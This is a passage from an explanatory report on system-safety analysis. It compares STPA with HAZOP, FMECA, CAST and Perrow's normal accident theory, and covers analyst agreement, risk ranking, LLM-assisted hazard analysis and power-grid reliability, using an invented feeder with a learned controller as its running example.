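| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

Participants found STPA the hardest to learn and the second most effective, but the differences in effectiveness are too small to support a ranking. The researchers have no ratings from after the haul truck workshop, so the scores come from at most 17 people. If two of them had rated STPA one point higher, its score would have nearly matched SAfER's.

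Hassall and colleagues also measured how much participants agreed about each method. If Pᵢ is the share of people who gave rating i, their measure is

−(P₁ ln P₁ + … + P₅ ln P₅) / ln 5

The measure of disagreement is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and 1 when all five ratings are equally common. STPA had the lowest value for overall effectiveness, so raters disagreed least about how effective it was. Hassall and colleagues think this suggests that STPA might do better than the other methods in a larger trial.

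The fixed order makes the ratings harder to interpret. By the time participants reached STPA in the afternoon, they had already analysed the same scenario three times. This could have helped them, because they knew the system, or lowered STPA's ratings, because they were tired and had little left to discover. Participants also had only about 75 minutes for each method, which is very short for an STPA.

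Participants particularly liked drawing the control structure, and one said it helped the team reach a shared view. Hassall and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the diagram and combining it with parts of the other methods. For a new system, a team would draw the diagram, use STPA's questions to find failures, rank them as in FMECA, and use SAfER to study people's decisions. Their review of earlier research, which kept 20 of more than 600 screened papers, also found no method clearly better and called the comparisons between traditional and newer methods "quite equivocal".

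The mining scenarios were hypothetical and did not describe a particular site or technology. None of the comparisons described so far tests a learned controller in working infrastructure.

### Measuring agreement

If two competent analysts get different results from the same method, a company's list of hazards depends on which analyst it hires. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) measured how much analysts' results differed when they investigated accidents with CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet. AcciMap places the causes of an accident at different levels, from equipment up to government, and draws links between the causes. AcciNet connects causes to a network of the tasks that people and machines perform.

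Thirty safety practitioners used all three methods to analyse the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, then repeated the exercise four weeks later. For CAST, the researchers provided a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors. Each analyst matched every factor to a control or feedback path, then chose a failure type from CAST's categories.

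The researchers scored agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares one set of answers with another:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

H (hits) is the number of answers in both sets, FA (false alarms) is the number only in the first, M (misses) is the number only in the second, and CR (correct rejections) is the number of options in neither set. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

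Suppose, for example, that two analysts each match 10 factors to one of five paths. There are 50 possible matches. The analysts agree on six factors and disagree on four, so H = 6, FA = 4 and M = 4. The other 36 matches are ones that neither analyst chose, so CR = 36. The score is

(6 × 36 − 4 × 4) / √(10 × 10 × 40 × 40) = 200 / 400 = 0.50

A simpler measure would count every option that the analysts treated the same way, which is 42 out of 50, or 84%. That figure overstates their agreement because most of it comes from options neither analyst chose. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about two factors out of 10, and the simple measure would still be 68%, while the coefficient would be 0.

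These were the results of the experiment:

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Analysts agreed with one another significantly more when they used CAST. But a score of 0.49 is about the same as in the invented example, where the analysts disagreed on four factors out of 10. The researchers regarded a hit rate above 80% as acceptable agreement. When analysts chose CAST's failure categories, only three of the 90 comparisons between them reached that level.

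The test may also have been easier for CAST. Analysts sorted 17 factors with CAST, 35 with AcciNet and 37 with AcciMap. AcciMap also required them to draw links between factors, which were especially hard to reproduce. The researchers suggest that the ready-made control structure and simple categories helped CAST. In a real investigation, analysts have to draw the structure and find the factors themselves, so they have many more chances to disagree.

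Experienced CAST investigators might agree more than these analysts did. Only two of the 30 rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high, and most had learned the method that day. The comparison between analysts also used only 10 people, chosen from those with more experience of safety work.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises an earlier study in which Goncalves Filho and colleagues compared four independent analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. When different analysts used the same method, the causes they found overlapped by 65% for CAST and 38% for AcciMap. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%, so the choice of method affected the findings more than the choice of analyst.

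Researchers have tested STPA in a similar way, against two other systems-based methods called EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. They compared analysts' results with the same analysts' results on another occasion and with a reference analysis. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but its reliability and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly. The test did not measure whether different analysts agree when they use STPA. CAST's score cannot be used as an estimate, because analysts using STPA have to imagine accidents instead of classifying the causes of a known one.

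Of these experiments, the one on the Uber crash comes closest to involving a learned controller. But its analysts worked from a prepared list of causes, so it tested how consistently they sorted those causes, not whether they could find a flaw in the car's software.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's view

The NRC has examined STPA as a regulator that might have to judge other people's analyses. It sponsored the 2021 investigation, which Thomas carried out with NRC staff through six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum. Fifty-nine staff took part, including inspectors, researchers and specialists in probabilistic risk assessment.

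In the workshops, Thomas randomly divided participants into groups of two to eight and gave them descriptions of two real systems from the nuclear industry. Both systems had flaws that the original designers and reviewers had missed or considered only superficially, but Thomas did not tell the groups this until they had handed in their results. Every group found real flaws. Groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results, which suggests that working in a group can even out some of the differences between individual analysts.

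These exercises show that people new to STPA can use it to find real problems, at least with an expert on hand to answer questions about the method. They do not show that the groups found the problems because of STPA, since no group spent the same time on a fault tree, and a fresh group might find old flaws with any careful method. Both systems were also known to be flawed, so the exercises could not show whether the groups would report serious problems in a sound system.

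The participating staff saw STPA as a useful complement to their existing work, particularly for software, maintenance and unexpected interactions. They did not want it to replace probabilistic risk assessment, and pointed out that this method had also found design problems. The NRC did not formally approve STPA.

The participants wrote the report's section on next steps themselves, and it is more cautious than the rest. They were most concerned that a company might argue its safety system did not need design diversity (a backup of a different design that would not share the same fault) because its STPA had found all the significant hazards.

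The staff did not think they could judge that argument yet. They had no guidance for reviewing an STPA and no criteria for deciding whether its analysts were competent. They also believed that current methods of checking a finished system would be inadequate without a diverse backup, even if the analysis had produced good requirements. Before writing guidance, they wanted to use STPA on a real project with an expert's help, partly to learn how much the result depends on the analyst.

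## What does STPA cost, and what does it leave out?

An STPA gives no probabilities, so a utility that finishes one has a long list of problems but no ranking of which to fix first.

### Why Leveson rejects likelihood

Many safety assessments sort problems on a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that nobody can estimate likelihood accurately. Records come from older systems that ran in different conditions, and software does not wear out at a measurable rate. People also tend to judge an event unlikely when they cannot easily imagine how it would happen.

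The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, for example, rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. That rating relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development, neither of which corrects a mistake in the requirements. An STPA of the same helicopter found "realistic and relatively likely" ways for all the supposedly improbable failures to occur. "Relatively likely" is a judgement of likelihood, so Leveson has not avoided such judgements entirely.

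In another case, the people responsible ignored an STPA of a naval vessel, and the vessel went into service based on its official assessment. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the collision sounds like one of the STPA's scenarios, but she calls this evidence anecdotal. It also omits how many of the STPA's other scenarios never happened.

Leveson suggests replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls, from strongest to weakest:

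1. Engineers can eliminate the cause through design.
2. Engineers can make the cause rarer or control it through design.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit the harm.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

In 2026 Leveson defined risk by the power of the controls instead of the probability of failures. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis she supervised, uses the effectiveness of mitigation as a proxy for probability in a new risk matrix. The proxy can mislead, because a very rare cause with weak controls may rank above a common one with moderately good controls.

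### Two constraints, one budget

Berger describes a method that brings likelihood back, the risk priority number. Experts score each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiply:

Unsafe control action = severity × time to respond × knowledge

Loss scenario = score of its unsafe control action × likelihood × knowledge

A high score for time means that the loss follows quickly. A high score for knowledge means that the analysts know little.

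Suppose the utility can afford only one of two constraints on the invented feeder this year. C-3 deals with stale readings and C-2 with wiring that engineers have not tested with the learned controller. The experts might score them like this:

| Factor | Stale reading (C-3) | Changed wiring (C-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 3 |
| Time to respond | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the unsafe control action | 2 | 4 |
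| Likelihood | 4 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the scenario | 2 | 3 |
| **Product** | **192** | **288** |

C-2 gets the money. But if one expert persuades the others to lower the likelihood of changed wiring from 2 to 1, C-2's product falls to 144 and the money goes to C-3 instead.

Reliable records could also reverse the decision. If stale readings cause $10,000 of damage three times a year and changed wiring causes the same damage once a year, C-3 prevents $30,000 of damage a year and C-2 only $10,000. C-2 ranked higher by priority number because the analysts knew less about it. Ranking it higher for that reason may be sensible caution with a learned controller, but the priority number does not measure expected damage. Leveson's scale would rate the two constraints the same, since both detect a condition and switch to a fallback.

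Multiplying the scores also assumes that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2, which may not be true. Berger found that scoring shifted the work instead of reducing it, though the ranking helped when engineers wrote safety requirements. Analysts can save effort by dropping low-scoring unsafe control actions before the fourth step, but at that point nobody has looked for their causes.

### The Loviisa comparison

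Analysts can also use STPA's scenarios in a probabilistic model. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment of the Loviisa Nuclear Power Plant*, took a first step by comparing an STPA with an existing model of one system at the Finnish plant. The system pumps water into the spent fuel pool if the main cooling fails and the water starts to boil away. Operators open its valves and start its pump themselves, and it has no learned component.

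The existing model contained 40 ways for 27 components to fail, and four operator errors. The STPA identified all of them and described the operator errors in more detail. The model gives a single probability to operators failing to recognise that they need the system or to operate it, while the STPA's scenarios distinguish an operator who follows the wrong instructions from one who cannot reach the valves because of flooding.

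Koivisto still concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the added time, and did not put its results into the model. One obstacle to doing so is that the number of scenarios depends on how far the analyst merges similar causes. If an analyst describes the same cause in three slightly different ways and gives each a probability of 0.01, the sum is 0.03 instead of 0.01. Koivisto's conclusion may also not apply to other systems, because supporters value STPA for finding software flaws, and a simple, hand-operated system gives it little chance to do so.

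### When is the list complete?

The third step ends when the analyst has judged every command in every listed context, but the fourth has no natural end. Analysts can merge or split causes as they like, so counting scenarios cannot show whether any are missing. Leveson concedes that no process of this kind can ensure completeness, but argues that a structured method discourages people from stopping at the first plausible cause.

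The older methods have the same problem. Leveson describes a 2022 study by Jamal, Thomas and colleagues of equipment that removes carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team had produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers had checked for gaps. The team had still missed the need to shut a gas valve when another unit tripped, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team that did not know about the fire anticipated its causes. This favors STPA, but one incident cannot show how much the STPA team missed.

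Engineers can keep checking their assumptions after the analysis ends. Leveson points out that accidents usually follow a change, and recommends recording the assumptions behind a design and watching for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, for example, Shell could have watched for changes in the catalyst. On the feeder, a change in switch positions could trigger a review of the controller. However, engineers can monitor only the assumptions they know they have made.

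### Controllers that lose track of each other

Even a long list can miss dangers that arise between controllers, because analysts usually consider one command at a time. In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat found such a danger among autonomous quarry vehicles they had already analysed with STPA. They found it using Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and the events that change them.

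In a Petri net, circles represent states and rectangles represent events. A dot in a circle means the system is in that state. An event can happen only when every circle leading into it contains a dot. When it happens, it removes those dots and puts new ones in the circles it leads to. Engineers can add delays and run the net as a simulation.

Baumgart and colleagues drew separate nets for a vehicle, its remote control and the fleet control system, then joined them. In one run, the vehicle had dots in both "automatic" and "remote". A real vehicle cannot be in both modes, but the result led them to a real danger. An operator might hand a vehicle back to fleet control by mistake and immediately ask for it again. With invented delays, this could happen:

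| Seconds | Event | Mode in fleet control's records | Vehicle's actual mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator hands back the vehicle; fleet control orders it into automatic mode | Automatic | Remote |
| 1 | Operator asks for it again; fleet control agrees and orders it into remote mode | Remote | Remote |
| 2 | The second order arrives | Remote | Remote |
| 3 | The delayed first order arrives | Remote | Automatic |

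The operator and fleet control now both believe the vehicle is under remote control, but it is in automatic mode. Each order was correct when fleet control sent it. Numbering the orders would let the vehicle ignore the older one, and if the vehicle also reported its actual mode, any mismatch would be visible. The feeder's fallback has a similar weakness, because some inverters could switch to their local rule while others keep following the controller's last order.

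An analyst using STPA can find such combinations, although Baumgart and colleagues say that analysing one command at a time makes this impossible. STPA covers commands given in the wrong order, and the analyst can include "an earlier order is still on its way" in the context. But the analyst has to think of that case, whereas a simulation can produce it unprompted. The comparison was also uneven, since the STPA results came from a first brainstorming session and the researchers built the Petri net specifically to find mismatched states.

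Petri nets have their own drawbacks. The researchers had to adjust the joined net by hand until the normal sequence worked, which they acknowledge can introduce errors. The number of state combinations also grows quickly. If a vehicle, its remote control and fleet control's record each have two states, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For eight vehicles, each with its own remote control, there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million.

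### Expert time

STPA produces a lot of work even for a small system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 20 control actions can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. If three people spent 15 minutes on each scenario, the fourth step alone would take 240 hours of their combined time. Berger advises that an experienced STPA analyst should lead the team and that the team should include at least one expert on the system.

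Leveson replies that other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard methods, particularly once analysts have some training and experience. In the fertilizer study, the STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and was allocated less than half the time, though the allocation may not show how long a full analysis would take. The students in Stuttgart took longer with STPA than with the older methods, and Leveson agrees that STPA's cost still needs to be compared with HAZOP's.

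### Language models as assistants

A language model can draft much of an STPA in minutes. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the *STPA Handbook* and asked it to analyse a generic satellite. Some teams were reportedly already using ChatGPT this way on safety-critical systems, but Thomas could find no careful studies of how well it worked.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that language models do the repetitive work while people make the important judgements. The researchers demonstrated this on an app that recommends hiking trails, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The analysis covered 20 groups of stakeholders and 145 losses, and the model suggested 1,159 hazards for less than $2. With human supervision, it merged these into 50. One was that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, which the researchers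 say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. Another was that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing solution, not a hazard. The demonstration shows that a model can suggest possible hazards cheaply, but it does not measure how many are right.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to stop models from skipping parts of the analysis. For every command, their software creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. Five models analysed a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Each model's average ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, partly because each model also writes the control structure. If a model leaves out a controller, the software creates no slots for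 that controller's commands, and the table looks complete anyway. The software also recorded eight cut-off answers from one model as "not applicable", which a hurried reviewer could read as a judgement that those commands were safe.

Tetteh and colleagues evaluated how the tool behaves, using 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations or overconfidence. Giving the model 21 written rules raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. A tool can respond safely and still miss a hazard, so this does not test whether its analysis is correct.

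Raeisdanaei and colleagues did test correctness. They gave GPT-4o the handbook's aircraft braking example and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which people familiar with STPA then judged:

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Loss scenarios | 98% | 2% | 0% |

The 98% figure is much too high. The prompt included hazards from the handbook's other examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is irrelevant to an analysis of an aircraft's brakes. Excluding these 22 leaves 27 correct and useful scenarios out of 50, or 54%. Several of the published examples also give a single cause, such as the structural failure of a wing, instead of a full scenario.

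The result for unsafe control actions is more credible, but with a sample of 50, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 22%. The handbook may also have been in the model's training data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that two earlier evaluations, of older models, found that at most about half of the output was correct. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs.

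The study also did not measure how many unsafe control actions the model missed, and a reviewer can delete a wrong entry more easily than notice a missing one. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) addresses omissions by querying a model several times and combining the answers. Its theoretical analysis predicts that the chance of an omission falls exponentially with the number of queries. If each query has a 30% chance of missing a scenario, the chance that five independent queries all miss it is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%. But queries to the same model are not fully independent. If the feeder's description does not mention the substation's transformer, all five queries may miss it.

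Models may be more useful for checking work people have already done. In a second test, Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses in five of the handbook's examples. It found every link in the handbook and suggested others. At least one of these, a link between exposing a non-patient to radiation and injuring a non-patient, looks like a real omission from the handbook.

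If a model wrote the whole analysis, engineers would have a lot to review. If each of 183 unsafe control actions led to four scenarios, there would be 732 scenarios to check. At five minutes each, that would take one expert 61 hours, and the expert would not have had the practice of working through the system first.

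## Does STPA guide engineers better than classifying systems by complexity and coupling?

STPA takes much longer than placing a system on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling, so it is worth the time only if engineers can act on the result. Guidance is easiest to act on when it specifies what to change, where to change it, who is responsible, and how to check that the change worked.

### The feeder and Cloudflare compared

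By Perrow's criteria, the invented feeder is tightly coupled. Its controller sends a command every minute, the voltage responds almost at once, and the only slack is what the designers built into the inverters. The feeder also has several signs of complexity that Perrow lists in *Accidents, Normal*, including feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding of the process, in this case of a neural network's weights. Cloudflare's network had a common-mode connection, meaning many parts depended on one. Every server relied on a file from a single database query, and a new configuration could reach most of them within seconds.

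This table applies the four tests to both approaches. The Cloudflare columns benefit from hindsight.

| Test | STPA, feeder | Classification, feeder | STPA, Cloudflare | Classification, Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change** | Add times to readings, and stop giving orders when readings are too old | Loosen the coupling | Reject oversized files and keep the last one that worked | Loosen the coupling |
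| **Place** | Meters and the controller's input | Not specified | File generator and traffic software | Not specified |
| **Who is responsible** | The controller, but no named team | Not specified | Two programs, but no named team | Not specified |
| **Check** | Send an old reading and confirm that the orders stop | Measure the coupling again, if anyone can | Load an oversized file on a test server and confirm that it keeps running | Measure the coupling again, if anyone can |

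STPA does better on every test, but it only partly passes the one on responsibility, because a constraint applies to a controller and a manager still has to assign someone to build it.

But the advice to loosen the coupling, though vague, suggests an important remedy for Cloudflare, which is to release configuration changes in stages. Neither the company's first list of remedies nor the questions from Entropic Thoughts included it. A reviewer who had asked only how fast one bad file could reach every server would probably have thought of it.

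Perrow's case studies often give better guidance than his chart. *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition) describes how NORAD, the North American air defence command, sent out false warnings of a missile attack. Its equipment continually sent a test message in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty chip changed the zero to a two. NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed monitors to show what the equipment was actually sending. These remedies would pass all four tests, but they came from tracing messages and identifying missing feedback, as an STPA analyst would, not from classifying the system.

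### Limiting what one controller can do

Engineers can turn the advice to loosen coupling into a specific limit by calculating the controller's effect on voltage. Suppose the inverters' local rule alone keeps customer voltage between 0.97 and 1.03, and the utility lets the learned controller add or subtract at most 0.1 of reactive power. On the rerouted line, where X is 0.20, the controller's worst command changes the voltage by 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02, so customers still receive between 0.95 and 1.05.

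The cap works whether the bad order comes from a stale reading, unfamiliar wiring, faulty retraining, an attacker or a cause nobody has listed. But it also reduces how much the controller can correct, and it doesn't limit the separate controller at the substation, which could still raise the voltage.

An STPA analyst could propose the same cap, and would need the voltage limits from the first step to calculate it. But working through scenarios one at a time tends to produce one remedy per scenario, while asking how much harm a single part could do leads to the cap more directly. *Risky business*, a review of a later book by Perrow, applies similar reasoning to whole societies, arguing that most of the best ways to reduce vulnerability to natural and industrial disasters also protect against terrorism.

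### Whether to build at all

An STPA usually begins after somebody has decided to build a system. It can reveal that a design cannot satisfy its constraints, but it does not weigh the remaining danger against the benefits. Perrow tried to do this with a second chart, which Piccard (2011), in *Book Review*, describes. One axis is the potential for catastrophe and the other is the cost of alternatives. Perrow sorted technologies into three groups:

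- **Abandon:** nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which could cause catastrophes and which Perrow thought society could replace at an acceptable cost.
- **Restrict:** some marine transport and DNA research.
- **Tolerate and improve:** chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road safety.

Perrow also considered who the victims would be. Operators accept some risk as part of their job, and passengers choose to travel, but bystanders and future generations have no such choice. An STPA that lists "injury to people" as a loss treats all these groups alike unless a stakeholder objects.

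Perrow's sorting is open to challenge. The *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review, *Normal Accidents*, points out that he called the balancing "impressionistic" and gave only a few pages to ordinary pollution. Giving pollution so little space favours abandoning nuclear power, because coal does much of its harm through pollution in normal operation.

Complexity and coupling alone also do not determine which group Perrow puts a system in. He classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled, yet wanted society to tolerate and improve them. The feeder controller would almost certainly go into the same group, since its worst accidents are local. That classification would support a decision to build the controller but would not help engineers make it safe.

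### How far to connect

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow recommends making operations smaller, moving them away from cities, making their owners pay for accidents, and separating parts that don't need to be together. For example, engineers could avoid putting a nuclear plant's spent fuel pools on top of the reactor.

A utility faces a similar choice when it decides how many feeders should share a model. Suppose it has 100 feeders, and any model has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. With 100 independently trained models, about one feeder a year will have a fault, and the chance of all 100 having one together is negligible. With a single shared model, the average is the same, but each year there is a 1% chance that all 100 feeders have the fault at once. An STPA of one feeder would produce the same scenarios in both cases.

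Perrow became somewhat less pessimistic about connections between systems after 2000, when many computers mishandled the new date but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that normal accident theory best fits single, hard-wired systems. Separate systems may be only loosely coupled, and people can often work around the one that failed.

### How far to trust an analysis

Perrow's theory also gives a reason to leave room for error after a thorough analysis. If no one can imagine some of the interactions, a long list of scenarios does not justify removing the last independent backup. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same worry. But the theory does not specify how much spare protection is enough, so on its own it could justify almost any amount.

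### Measuring complexity and coupling

Classifying systems by complexity and coupling helps engineers only if they place each system correctly. Perrow warns in *Normal Accidents* that complexity and coupling are matters of degree, and that most interactions are simple and expected even in complex systems. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, so the two axes are not independent.

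Frederick Wolf tried to replace judgement with measurement in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). According to *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005), Wolf modelled a refinery as processing units joined by pipes, with points where operators monitor and control conditions such as flow and pressure. From this model he calculated an index of complexity, which represents the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Such numbers grow very fast; ten valves that can each be open or shut have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

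Wolf found that complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, and more fires and explosions. This supports Perrow's choice of complexity and coupling as axes, but a more complex refinery also has more pipes that can leak. A count of releases includes both system accidents and ordinary component failures. The results therefore do not show that unforeseeable interactions caused the extra accidents, or that better control could not have prevented them.

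Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases (p = 0.01). Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the process itself, which would give managers something to act on.

Perrow describes a case of this at sea. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* took a shorter route through the Scilly Isles to save about six hours and catch the tide. The ship hit rocks and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow says the pressure to save time had reduced the slack and made the voyage more complex and more tightly coupled.

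Sammarco, a mining safety researcher, tried to measure the complexity of computer systems from their requirements. The method maps which variables depend on which others and applies 15 measures to the map. One of them counts independent paths:

V = arrows − points + 2

For four points in a row joined by three arrows, V is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. If seven arrows join the same four points, V is 7 − 4 + 2 = 5.

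Sammarco asked 32 people to operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting system. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the 15 complexity measures correlated with their ratings. The study is a careful start, but it measured people's impressions, not accidents. The measures cover only three of Perrow's 13 attributes, and none of the three concerns coupling. If engineers replaced a written rule with a neural network that had the same inputs and outputs, the map of requirements could stay the same even though the system became harder to predict.

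Coupling is easier to estimate than complexity. An engineer can divide the time people need to stop a fault by the time the fault takes to spread. If the feeder's manager needs an hour to withdraw a model that gives an order every minute, the ratio is 60. Cloudflare's staff needed about two hours to find the cause of the outage. If the bad file took ten seconds to reach most servers, the ratio is about 720 (7,200 seconds / 10 seconds).

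However, a low ratio does not make a system safe. Google's unannounced quota cut took effect after about 30 days, or 720 hours, and the service went down. If cancelling the cut would have taken an hour, the ratio was only about 0.001.

### Hopkins's critique

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly, is wrong in some crucial respects, and has very limited relevance to policy. He also thinks that later attempts to add group interests and power to the theory have replaced it instead of extending it.

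Perrow largely concedes that his theory covers few accidents. He writes in *Accidents, Normal* that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. This is a serious limitation for engineers, who also want to prevent avoidable disasters. STPA does not require them to decide in advance which kind of accident they face.

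Hopkins's complaint about definitions also remains reasonable, since each attempt at measurement has covered only one kind of system. But the claim about policy goes too far, because a utility can use the idea of coupling to decide how many feeders should share a model, even without a precise scale.

*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* objects that a plant's accident-free record does not disprove normal accident theory, because a normal accident could still happen. An analyst can also draw the system's boundary so that a given accident does or does not count as normal. STAMP also fits any accident, so explaining past accidents is poor evidence for either theory. The usefulness of their advice is a better basis for choosing between them.

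### Evidence from power grids

Power grids show how hard it is to test Perrow's theory. Brown (2018), in *Keeping the Lights On*, explains that a grid is tightly coupled by Perrow's definition because electricity has to be generated at the moment it is used, and storing it was rarely affordable. Batteries have since become more common, which loosens this coupling but adds controllers.

The studies that Brown reviews disagree. Mazur and Metcalfe compared three American grids in 2012 and found no relationship between size and reliability, which counts against the idea that larger, more integrated grids are more dangerous. Brown objects that their data ran only from 2007 to 2010 and so excluded the 2003 blackout. Normal accidents may be decades apart, so a few years without one are weak evidence either way.

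Dobson, Carreras and Newman found evidence more favourable to Perrow in 22 years of outage records. If parts of a grid failed independently, very large blackouts would be extremely rare. For example, if blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution, only about one in 8,100 of the blackouts above average size would be more than ten times the average. The records instead follow a power law, in which frequency falls much more slowly with size. If the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size, one in ten of the above-average blackouts would be that large. This shows that failures on a grid depend on each other, as Perrow's idea of coupling implies, but not that operators could never understand or prevent them.

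The same group's simulations suggest why upgrades may help less than engineers expect. A stronger grid can carry more load, so demand grows until the grid is close to its limit again. In the simulations, larger grids also had a higher risk of large blackouts and a lower risk of small ones. Beyond some size, connecting more of the grid may therefore do more harm than good. Engineers can use STPA to identify who must control a new connection, but not to calculate whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

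Brown thinks power engineers should pay more attention to Perrow and suggests studying the point at which redundancy adds more complexity than protection. That is a good research question, but an engineer could not use the answer to decide which relay to change.

### What a learned component changes

A learned component can move a system towards the complex, tightly coupled corner of Perrow's chart or away from it. For example, a good solar forecast gives control-room staff hours to arrange reserves, which loosens the coupling between a passing cloud and a shortage. In either case, engineers cannot tell from the system's new position on the chart which reading, command or piece of software needs attention.

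STPA is better than classification at showing engineers where to act, but it assumes that someone can state a constraint and that some controller can enforce it. The feeder's voltage limit meets both conditions if the limiter has a fresh reading. For a driverless car, "stay out of closed lanes" is easy to state but hard to enforce. With a coding agent, even stating the constraint may be difficult, because a rule against deleting a live environment does not cover all the other changes that could make the environment unusable.

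If nobody can enforce a constraint, the organisation can only give the component less authority, connect it to fewer things, or not use it. These choices are close to Perrow's. The freeway ban that California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed on Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026 resembles his middle category, because it restricts the technology without abandoning it.

### Choosing where to use STPA

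The two approaches work well together because classification is quick and STPA is detailed. A utility could draw a coarse control structure for each of its systems, estimate how fast and how far a fault would spread, and do a full STPA where the potential harm is greatest. The results might look like this:

| System | Time for a fault to spread | Area affected | Full STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that installs new models | Minutes | 300 feeders | First |
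| Learned controller on one feeder | About a minute | One district | Second |
| Solar forecast | Hours | Whole region, with conventional reserves available | Third |

Engineers might otherwise have started with the neural network because it is the least familiar part. The installation program may contain no machine learning, but it can send one bad model to every district. The other systems still need at least the coarse diagram, because Google's quota system would have ranked low on speed.

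Perrow's signs of complexity can also help during the analysis. One of them is physical closeness, which a control structure usually leaves out. *Normal Accidents* describes how the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck near New Orleans and tore its hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil leaked into the pump room and then through a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. No command or reading travelled along that path, so an analyst would have been more likely to find it by asking what else was nearby.

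The utility should also recheck the coupling after adding its new constraints. On the feeder, C-3 makes the learned controller hand over to the inverters' local rule when its readings are too old. If all 300 feeders receive their readings through one data centre, a single stalled link will make every controller hand over at about the same time. Each handover would count as a safe response in an STPA of one feeder, but across the whole grid C-3 adds a common-mode connection. Engineers should therefore simulate all 300 handovers together before they install it.
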